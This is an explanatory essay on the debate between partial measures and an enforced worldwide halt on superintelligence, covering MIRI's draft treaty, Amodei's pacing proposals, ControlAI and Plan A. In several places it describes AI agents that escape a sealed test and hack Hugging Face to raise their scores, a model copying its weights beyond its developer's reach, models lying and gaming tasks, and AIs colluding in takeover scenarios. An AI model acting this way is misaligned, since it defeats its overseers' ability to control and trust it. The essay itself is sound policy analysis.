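# Partial measures against AI catastrophe and the demand for a worldwide halt

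## What are the two sides arguing about?

Many AI companies say they aim to build systems that surpass people at every kind of mental work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, expect such a system to kill everyone and think only an enforced, worldwide halt to its development would help. Others who take the danger seriously think smaller steps, such as company commitments, safety laws or a slower pace, can each remove a meaningful part of it. Specialists argued about this among themselves for years. In 2026 the dispute reached the US Congress, where two members proposed a ban, and the head of Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology, asked lawmakers to limit how fast his own industry moves.

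### The terms

Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses nearly the same definition. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. A single system would have to outdo the best chemists at chemistry, the best generals at planning and the best engineers at writing software, and also be ahead at everything else. The lawmakers Sanders and Casar use the word more loosely in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applying it to systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI about as good as an ordinary professional at most desk work might fall under their ban but not meet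 MIRI's definition.

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, train the most capable AI models of the day. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, that make up the model. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion weights and tell what behaviour they produce. Weights are also easy to copy, and anyone who copies them has the model. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from US companies.

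FLOP is the unit for the size of a training run. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 of them (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). People who want to regulate AI like this measure because they can write it into law as a number, and because a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can in principle find and count.

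An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It has goals here only in the sense that a chess program has the goal of winning. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents inside a sealed environment. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, the agents found a flaw in an internal service, got out onto the open internet, and inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Although nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, they broke in to get information that raised their scores.

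Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. For example, if a model copied its own weights to computers that its developer could not reach, switching off the original would not stop the copy. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because people can turn off a misaligned system that is weak enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

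### The positions

The case for a halt starts from a claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They say that companies grow these systems by training and cannot choose the goals that result, that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and that people would lose a conflict with it. If they are right, it hardly matters who builds it or where, and restraint by one company or country leaves the danger in place. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt that covers every country. Their case does not require the book's certainty, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They grant that a worldwide pause of only five years might reduce the risk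 substantially, though it might not be enough, but they make no similar allowance for a halt that covers only some countries.

Amodei, the most prominent defender of partial measures, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI systems and how well societies govern them. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He wants pacing instead, which means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. He thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Readers may discount his argument because he runs a company that profits if he is right. Kraus, a journalist outside the industry, holds a related view. He thinks tighter security at AI companies and biology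 laboratories would make a takeover harder, and that measures short of a treaty could prove valuable, particularly if superintelligence turns out to be fairly easy to align.

Much of the disagreement is about that "if". Kraus identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who thinks that alignment is far out of reach, that the machine would win, and that society won't respond to the danger before then has little reason to value partial measures. Doubt about any of these is a reason to think such measures could help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has fewer doubts. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but still thinks that even Anthropic's standard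 of care is woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

The two sides overlap more than their slogans suggest, since both include supporters of a global pause. The blogger Scott Alexander supports one but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to prepare for a world without it. He objects to campaigners who tell safety-minded companies and their staff to stop on their own, because he thinks this wrecks those preparations. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disputes nearly every step of that argument but also favours a pause.

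A third group thinks the risk is small and rejects both programmes, mostly because of the harm they would do. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which demands an indefinite worldwide moratorium, drew this objection in an online discussion. One reader put the chance of ruin at about 1% and argued that delaying life-extending medicine might lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. The objection therefore depends on the delay being very harmful, as well as on the risk being low.

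Some opponents of regulation would make their case even if the risk were large. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complains that Amodei has plans for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. He adds that rules which only companies with large legal teams can meet would let incumbents shut out new competitors. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* takes a milder position, proposing to leave development alone, make companies disclose their safety practices and trust the courts to compensate people for harm. Both of the camps worried about catastrophe disagree with this proposal because compensation after the event, though it works for most products, cannot remedy extinction.

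### What "near-wartime" means

A halt can fairly be called "near-wartime" because governments would take powers over the AI industry that they normally take only in an emergency, and would be ready to use force against anyone who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate and monitor AI chips, cap the size of training runs, and ban a narrow range of research that they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do.

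In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. He wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. The 2025 draft treaty is milder. It starts with diplomacy and sanctions, then allows countries to escalate to unspecified other means of disrupting a project, which could include military force.

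The word "near" also matters, because people would keep using existing AI and nobody proposes to mobilise the rest of the economy. The drafters also note that even in peacetime, the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A halt would extend such powers to equipment that private companies own and use for ordinary business.

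### From a company pledge to a worldwide halt

Most of the measures under discussion fall somewhere between a promise that a company makes to the public and a treaty with inspectors.

| Measure | What it does | Who must consent | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | A company promises precautions | The company | The company itself |
| Transparency law | Developers must publish their safety practices and report incidents | The lawmakers of one state or country | That state or country |
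| Mandatory testing | Developers must test models for listed dangers | National lawmakers | A regulator, with outside auditors |
| Power to block a release | Officials can keep an unsafe model off the market | National lawmakers | A regulator willing to say no |
| Legal speed limit | A new model must wait before it helps to build the next one | National lawmakers | A regulator that can see inside the company |
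| Agreement among a few states | Several countries accept common limits | Each government that joins | Each government at home, with checks by the others |
| Worldwide halt | Development towards superintelligence stops everywhere | The US and China first, then nearly every other state | A coalition of states, by inspection, sanctions and in the last resort force |

Pledges can be precise. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. A company can also make its promises easier to check by hosting an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's. The best-known transparency law is California's SB 53. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) reports that the law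 defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damages, a threshold far below extinction.

The newest idea is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may work on its successor. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study each model before it speeds up work on the next one.

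The four kinds of law in the table differ greatly in strength but face the same procedural requirements in Washington. By Wiblin's count, a bill needs 60 of 100 Senate votes and the president's signature, or 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a veto. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, and President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. A transparency law is easier to get mainly because a single state can pass one.

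Even a measure that people agree to may not be enforced. Two House members, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combines independent audits with an emergency power to shut models down. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that a single Commerce Department official would be responsible for enforcing it. If that official took no interest, nobody else could act, because the bill would permanently displace state law.

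The order in the table doesn't show that measures differ in reach as well as in strictness. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. That is stricter than anything Amodei proposes, but it would bind only those under US jurisdiction. For the rest of the world, the bill would make international agreements an aim of US policy, so it would be a partial measure until other countries followed.

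### How the debate got here

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced online that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but in it he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was unattainable.

In March 2023 an open letter urged AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in his article that he respected the letter but thought it understated the problem, and he asked for an indefinite moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Amodei has since said that slowing down made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He likened studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

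*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. MIRI's draft treaty, which followed in November, described how such a prohibition might work. Yudkowsky had already set out its main elements in his 2023 article: a cap on training, the tracking of chips, and worldwide scope.

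The other side changed its position more. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip export controls, which his company had long supported, were "not enough". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he now wanted mandatory testing for risks including biological weapons and loss of control. In July, Hugging Face was attacked, and 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter. They asked the US government to help develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible but, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they did not ask for a slowdown.

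Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The next day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban AI superintelligence. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that hours later the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down.

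On 30 November Amodei published his outline for legislation, including the speed limit, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collected replies, mostly from people who wanted more than he proposed. Casar repeated his call for a ban. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them, since the one federal bill it had supported contained none of them.

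## What would a worldwide halt involve?

The most detailed plan for a halt is MIRI's draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues set out fifteen articles with numbers, deadlines and rules for inspectors. The US and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, since most frontier AI development happens in those two countries. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the definitions. The drafters expect nearly all other countries to follow, some because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, and others under threat of sanctions.

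### Limits on training and chips

Under the agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and supervision, while smaller runs would need no permission. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without such a limit, a company could keep improving an old model without training a new one.

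DeepSeek-R1's training run used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could still use both models, but nobody could lawfully train another on that scale. The limit is therefore a little below models that were already close to the frontier in 2025. The drafters set it low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

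The coalition also needs to know who is training AI models, so the agreement covers hardware. Owners would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models on them.

The two limits are fairly well matched. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and eight years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could start a run that needs approval without asking for it. The coalition would depend mostly on informants to find out.

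Finding chips people have already bought is harder than counting new ones. Governments would compare manufacturers' sales records with what owners declare. Satellites can pick out sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their electrical substations and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters draw as much power as a large data centre and could conceal one. Smaller clusters leave fewer traces, so Scher and colleagues suggest interviews, payments to owners who hand chips in, and sting operations against smugglers. The book's draft gives governments 120 days to gather all the clusters it covers.

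### Limits on research

Limits on hardware would fail within a few years if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the 10^24 limit after about 15 months, and could do so without anyone's approval after about five and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

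The agreement would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The US and China would interview people who used to do the banned work, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They base this partly on the contributor lists that companies publish with their models.

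Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But the drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, and that intelligence agencies might miss them. Restricting research is probably the least enforceable part of the plan, and the training limits depend on it. In the July 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues still describe their proposal as technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken it.

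### Inspections and force

A member that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council agreed, the country concerned would have 24 hours to open the site. The Council decides by consensus, so while the US and China are its only members, either could block an inspection on its own soil. (The book's draft has a council of 15 that decides by majority.) Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having both countries run their own verification, with access to everything the technical body learns. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

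Members would normally begin by responding to a violator with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by hacking it, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military action. A country that did this would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action and could call for sanctions if it found the action unnecessary or disproportionate. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others against outsiders, but would not have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves.

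A country could leave with 12 months' notice. It would have to give up its large chip clusters as it left, and the others could still attack its facilities if it then tried to build superintelligence. The agreement has no end date. The drafters suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems reliably for years and experts agree that their methods work.

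### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all of this at once, and their Appendix C describes a path with six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. The two governments open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems every year, and warn each other before very large training runs.
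3. They negotiate the ban and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely, using what they have learned.

Everything in stages 1 and 2 is a partial measure, so even MIRI's plan includes the kind of step that advocates of a halt often dismiss. The paper calls the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", but it also says that a staged approach would let governments act before there is the will for a full agreement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not get any clearer before it is too late. Little in the first two stages would slow AI down, so the danger of this route depends a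 lot on how long those stages last.

### ControlAI's prohibition

ControlAI, a campaign group, also wants a ban but would start with Britain's parliament. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors, and commit the country to begin leading negotiations on an international agreement. Like Sanders and Casar's bill in the US, it would cover one country until others joined.

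ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* gives more detail about what national laws should contain. They would ban anyone from deliberately developing superintelligence, and ban dangerous capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research. Before running an AI, a company would have to show that the AI won't use a banned capability. This could be stricter than MIRI's FLOP limit, because nobody can yet work out from a model's weights how it will behave. Regulators might have to refuse models far smaller than DeepSeek-R1 if they wanted something close to proof, though the rule might stop very little if they accepted ordinary test results.

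The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to solve the problem for at least 20 years through international coordination. A forerunner of the plan was a treaty that ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, drafted before MIRI drafted its own. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of computation, which an international agency would enforce.

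### Plan A, a slowdown that keeps going

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

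Kokotajlo explained the plan in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In 2029 the two governments would stop AI development for about six months while they installed monitoring equipment. Companies would then resume training more capable models, but could not let AI systems improve themselves in a runaway loop. They would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though not the weights or their customers' conversations. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that both governments would raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same time and by the same amount.

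When AI systems reach the level of the best human experts, development stops again. Developers keep the systems in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies monitor them, and use them to work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Under Kokotajlo's slowdown, change would still be very fast by ordinary standards. The economy would double every year for part of the 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. In MIRI's plan, governments would forbid the training that leads to AI systems capable of this.

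| | MIRI's agreement | ControlAI's plan | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Superintelligence, and precursors such as automated AI research | Runaway self-improvement, and for some years all progress beyond top human level |
| What continues | Use of existing models, small training runs, narrow systems | AI that a company can show won't use forbidden capabilities | Training up to a ceiling that rises over time |
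| For how long | As long as necessary, possibly decades | At least 20 years | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Who has to agree | The US and China, then nearly every other state | One parliament, then other governments | The US and China, then every state with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain |

The plans also differ in how much danger their authors would accept. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, which is higher than the 10% that Scher and colleagues reject as too dangerous. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

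### What governments would have to believe

Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they think leaders would act if they understood the risk. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that reluctant countries would want to join out of fear for their own lives. This is a good answer to the worry that a selfish government would cheat, since its members would die too. It doesn't help with a government that has heard the argument and thinks it is wrong.

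Plan A requires less agreement about extinction. Kokotajlo thinks an American official who doubts that AI will escape human control might still fear that a president or a chief executive could use superintelligence to become a dictator, or that a rival would start a war to stop the US from getting it first. China might want a deal because it is behind. But he suspects that Chinese leaders currently don't take loss of control very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. His team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

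One reader of *AI 2040* thought even this assumed too much. He wrote that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that a government frightened of powerful AI companies might take them over, which would be popular and easier to explain than a treaty.

Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In quite a few of them, the US and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent system had escaped. Role-playing is weak evidence about real governments, but the exercises suggest that the will for a halt could appear suddenly and could come too late to be useful.

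### Secret projects and better algorithms

A government might try to evade a halt by hiding a project. Alexander reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, because frontier AI requires it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to check some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. A halt focused on data centres would avoid the worst of these obstacles.

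The equipment isn't ready, however, and Alexander thinks it would take a year or two. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya presents a design that engineers could fit to existing data centres, and asks specialists to point out its flaws. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI would be difficult. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling is also a problem, because if China's government doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't prove its good faith even when it wants to.

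The estimate of more than a decade also assumes that nobody finds a much more efficient way to build AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post thought researchers would probably find and publish one if they could keep talking freely, and he wanted penalties for spreading new methods. The project replied that it does propose to slow work on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge a company's safety claims. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials discovered a more efficient method in secret. Each government could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing.

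Kokotajlo replies more generally that if a hidden project with a small share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies, with nearly all the chips, could probably get there in a few months. Anyone who fears such a project should therefore be even more afraid of carrying on as we are. This is a strong argument for doing something, but it doesn't show that either plan would work. If superintelligence needs very little hardware, MIRI's agreement would depend on its research ban, and Plan A would publish much of what a secret project needs.

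### State power

Governments could abuse the powers that a halt would give them over researchers and chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for democracy, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent.

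Their comparison holds only if somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. The comparison should therefore persuade people more hopeful about alignment than the drafters are. For someone who shares MIRI's pessimism, the case for accepting these powers is that extinction would be worse.

Kokotajlo denies that Plan A would create a global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else watched. He thinks publishing the training process would make it much harder for a president or a company to build AIs secretly loyal to them. That would help but might not be enough. In one of his group's exercises, the developers solved alignment, but the American president made himself dictator, and he and Xi Jinping divided the world.

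### Benefits lost and a rush to finish

MIRI's drafters accept that a halt would deprive the world of some of the benefits of AI. They would keep existing models in use and make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change society about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years. But cures and inventions that need more capable systems would have to wait. Alexander says a long delay would also leave people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. He therefore thinks a delay of decades is justified, but not one of centuries. Semafor reports that people who want faster development reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, and without that premise even a short delay looks like a waste.

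Talk of a ban might also make companies hurry to finish their biggest training runs before it took effect. The book's draft treaty would reduce the reward for doing so. It counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so the owner could keep using the model but could train it with only another 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of what DeepSeek-R1 took. This limit would do little to help if the model were already dangerous when the ban began. Scher and colleagues say governments would then have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections.

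Kokotajlo worries that a company might make a breakthrough while diplomats are still negotiating. He now wishes his team had shown the US regulating its own industry first, then inviting China to match it. He thinks this would let China catch up slightly, but American companies would already be regulated during the negotiations.

### If the deal collapses

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown mainly because he doesn't expect a shutdown to last. When it ended, companies would go back to full speed, perhaps having made little progress on alignment. In about two of his group's exercises, the players restricted computing power so tightly that alignment research barely advanced, then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over.

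Plan A has a similar weakness, because companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. In Kokotajlo's example, a developer is a year away from superintelligence in 2029. If the deal broke down in 2033, the extra chips and four more years of progress might cut that year to a month. He would therefore let the US and China destroy each other's new data centres. Chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending a code, or each country could build in places the other could easily seize, such as Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones.

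The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this threat would be credible. By then both economies would depend on the chips, and a government might let its rival cheat rather than carry out the threat and wreck its own economy too. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen if a country said it had solved alignment and the others were only half convinced, but he expects that governments would still act if they were frightened enough. Davidson would rather limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve, because if the deal failed, building data centres would still take years. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

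MIRI's agreement would also leave a lot of hardware in place. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, whereas it could need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspections and the threat of force to deter violations. They also mention kill switches and data centres in third countries as possible additions, so the two plans are similar on this point. Kokotajlo says he might favour a shutdown if he became convinced that governments could sustain such a deal for decades.

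## Why do its advocates think anything less would fail?

MIRI (2024) believes that "nothing less than" a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Critics complain that the reasoning behind such claims is hard to pin down. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that there is no standard argument or single text for them to answer. (They have a stake in this, since their critics say that their own work will destroy the world.) The part of the argument that concerns partial measures has five steps:

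1. Nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods.
2. The first serious failure would be final.
3. One builder, anywhere in the world, is enough.
4. Partial measures change none of this.
5. Partial measures therefore only postpone the catastrophe, and not for long.

### Can present methods align a superintelligence?

Scher and colleagues start from the failures of today's models. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can fairly easily get around this by rewording a request. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues argue that companies that can't solve these problems are unlikely to solve much harder ones, especially if the harder ones appear only when AI is too capable for people to recover from a mistake.

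Yudkowsky and Soares add an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, yet people ended up craving ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful and honest might likewise produce a system with other goals, which nobody notices until its circumstances change. But Adler stresses in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the two men expect people could solve alignment by trial and error if they had enough tries. According to a footnote quoted in a discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

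Kraus replies that no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas an AI company can pause training, test the model and change course. His main reason for optimism is that AI systems could speed up alignment research. He thinks it is hard to rule out a system clever enough to have useful ideas and still safe enough to work with.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to discover the right techniques by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are correct. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly, or that people could align those systems or get useful work out of misaligned ones. But they write that the plan "might work" if companies had a detailed version of it and were much more careful than they are now. This concession is significant because it means a law that made companies more careful could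 improve the odds.

The claim that humans can't recognise a correct solution is also a problem for MIRI. In the comments on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, someone speaking for the institute wrote that major progress on alignment would be a real reason to be less confident in a shutdown. That is a fair test, but if people couldn't tell good solutions from bad ones, nobody could apply it, and governments couldn't know when to end a halt.

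### Would the first serious failure be final?

The fullest defence of this premise is Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). One of his examples is Viking 1, a Mars lander whose software NASA could update by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including the updates engineers relied on to fix errors.

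Another example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and understood the relevant physics and chemistry well, but no test on Earth would have reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky thinks the move from testing weak AI systems to running one that could kill everyone would be similar. He accepts that earlier tests teach people something but doubts they teach enough, and a failure would leave nobody to try again.

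Kraus doubts that there will be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one that could defeat humanity. If capabilities grow without a sudden jump, engineers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky answers that even gradual change can be too fast to learn from. In 1940 the German army crossed into France one battalion at a time, and France still had no chance to rebuild its fortifications in the right place. But the example doesn't show that AI progress *will* be too fast, and several partial measures are attempts to slow it down.

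Kraus also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would win. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* retells the book's story, in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will need the AI to find cures. Kraus replies that cheaper AI models could watch such a system for signs of scheming, and that billions of other capable AI agents might get in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with each other and leave humans out, on the assumption that nobody would know how to steer them either.

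Some space missions do succeed, even when repair is impossible. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years, although no technician could reach it. Yudkowsky attributes such successes to extreme caution and years of preparation. If alignment is like this, rules that force AI companies to take more care could decide whether the first attempt works. But he thinks alignment is much harder. He compares AI companies to medieval alchemists, and says that even NASA's best people in the 1970s could not have come close to making a virus that stops ageing.

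A lot depends on whether aligning a superintelligence is currently more like sending a probe to Mars or more like making that virus. The essay explains the difference well, but analogies can't show which one applies.

### Is one builder enough?

Yudkowsky thinks it makes little difference which company builds superintelligent AI first. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's staff are noticeably better, but "None of this makes a difference". In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he applies the same reasoning to countries. He argues that closing one company or one country's data centres would not change the overall course, so only a worldwide treaty on specialised AI hardware can deal with the danger.

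This argument is convincing if every builder is nearly certain to fail. If a careful company has a better chance than a careless one, it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence and under what rules. The premise also doesn't imply that every country must consent to a halt. Governments could, for example, prevent a reckless project in an unwilling country by denying it chips.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a different reason to worry about the number of builders. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, since it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. On this view, a second or third builder would add to the danger even if everyone had solved alignment. Nielsen also thinks a lot of alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, some partial measures do harm as well as good, and people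 have to judge each one separately.

### Licensing, a joint project and defence

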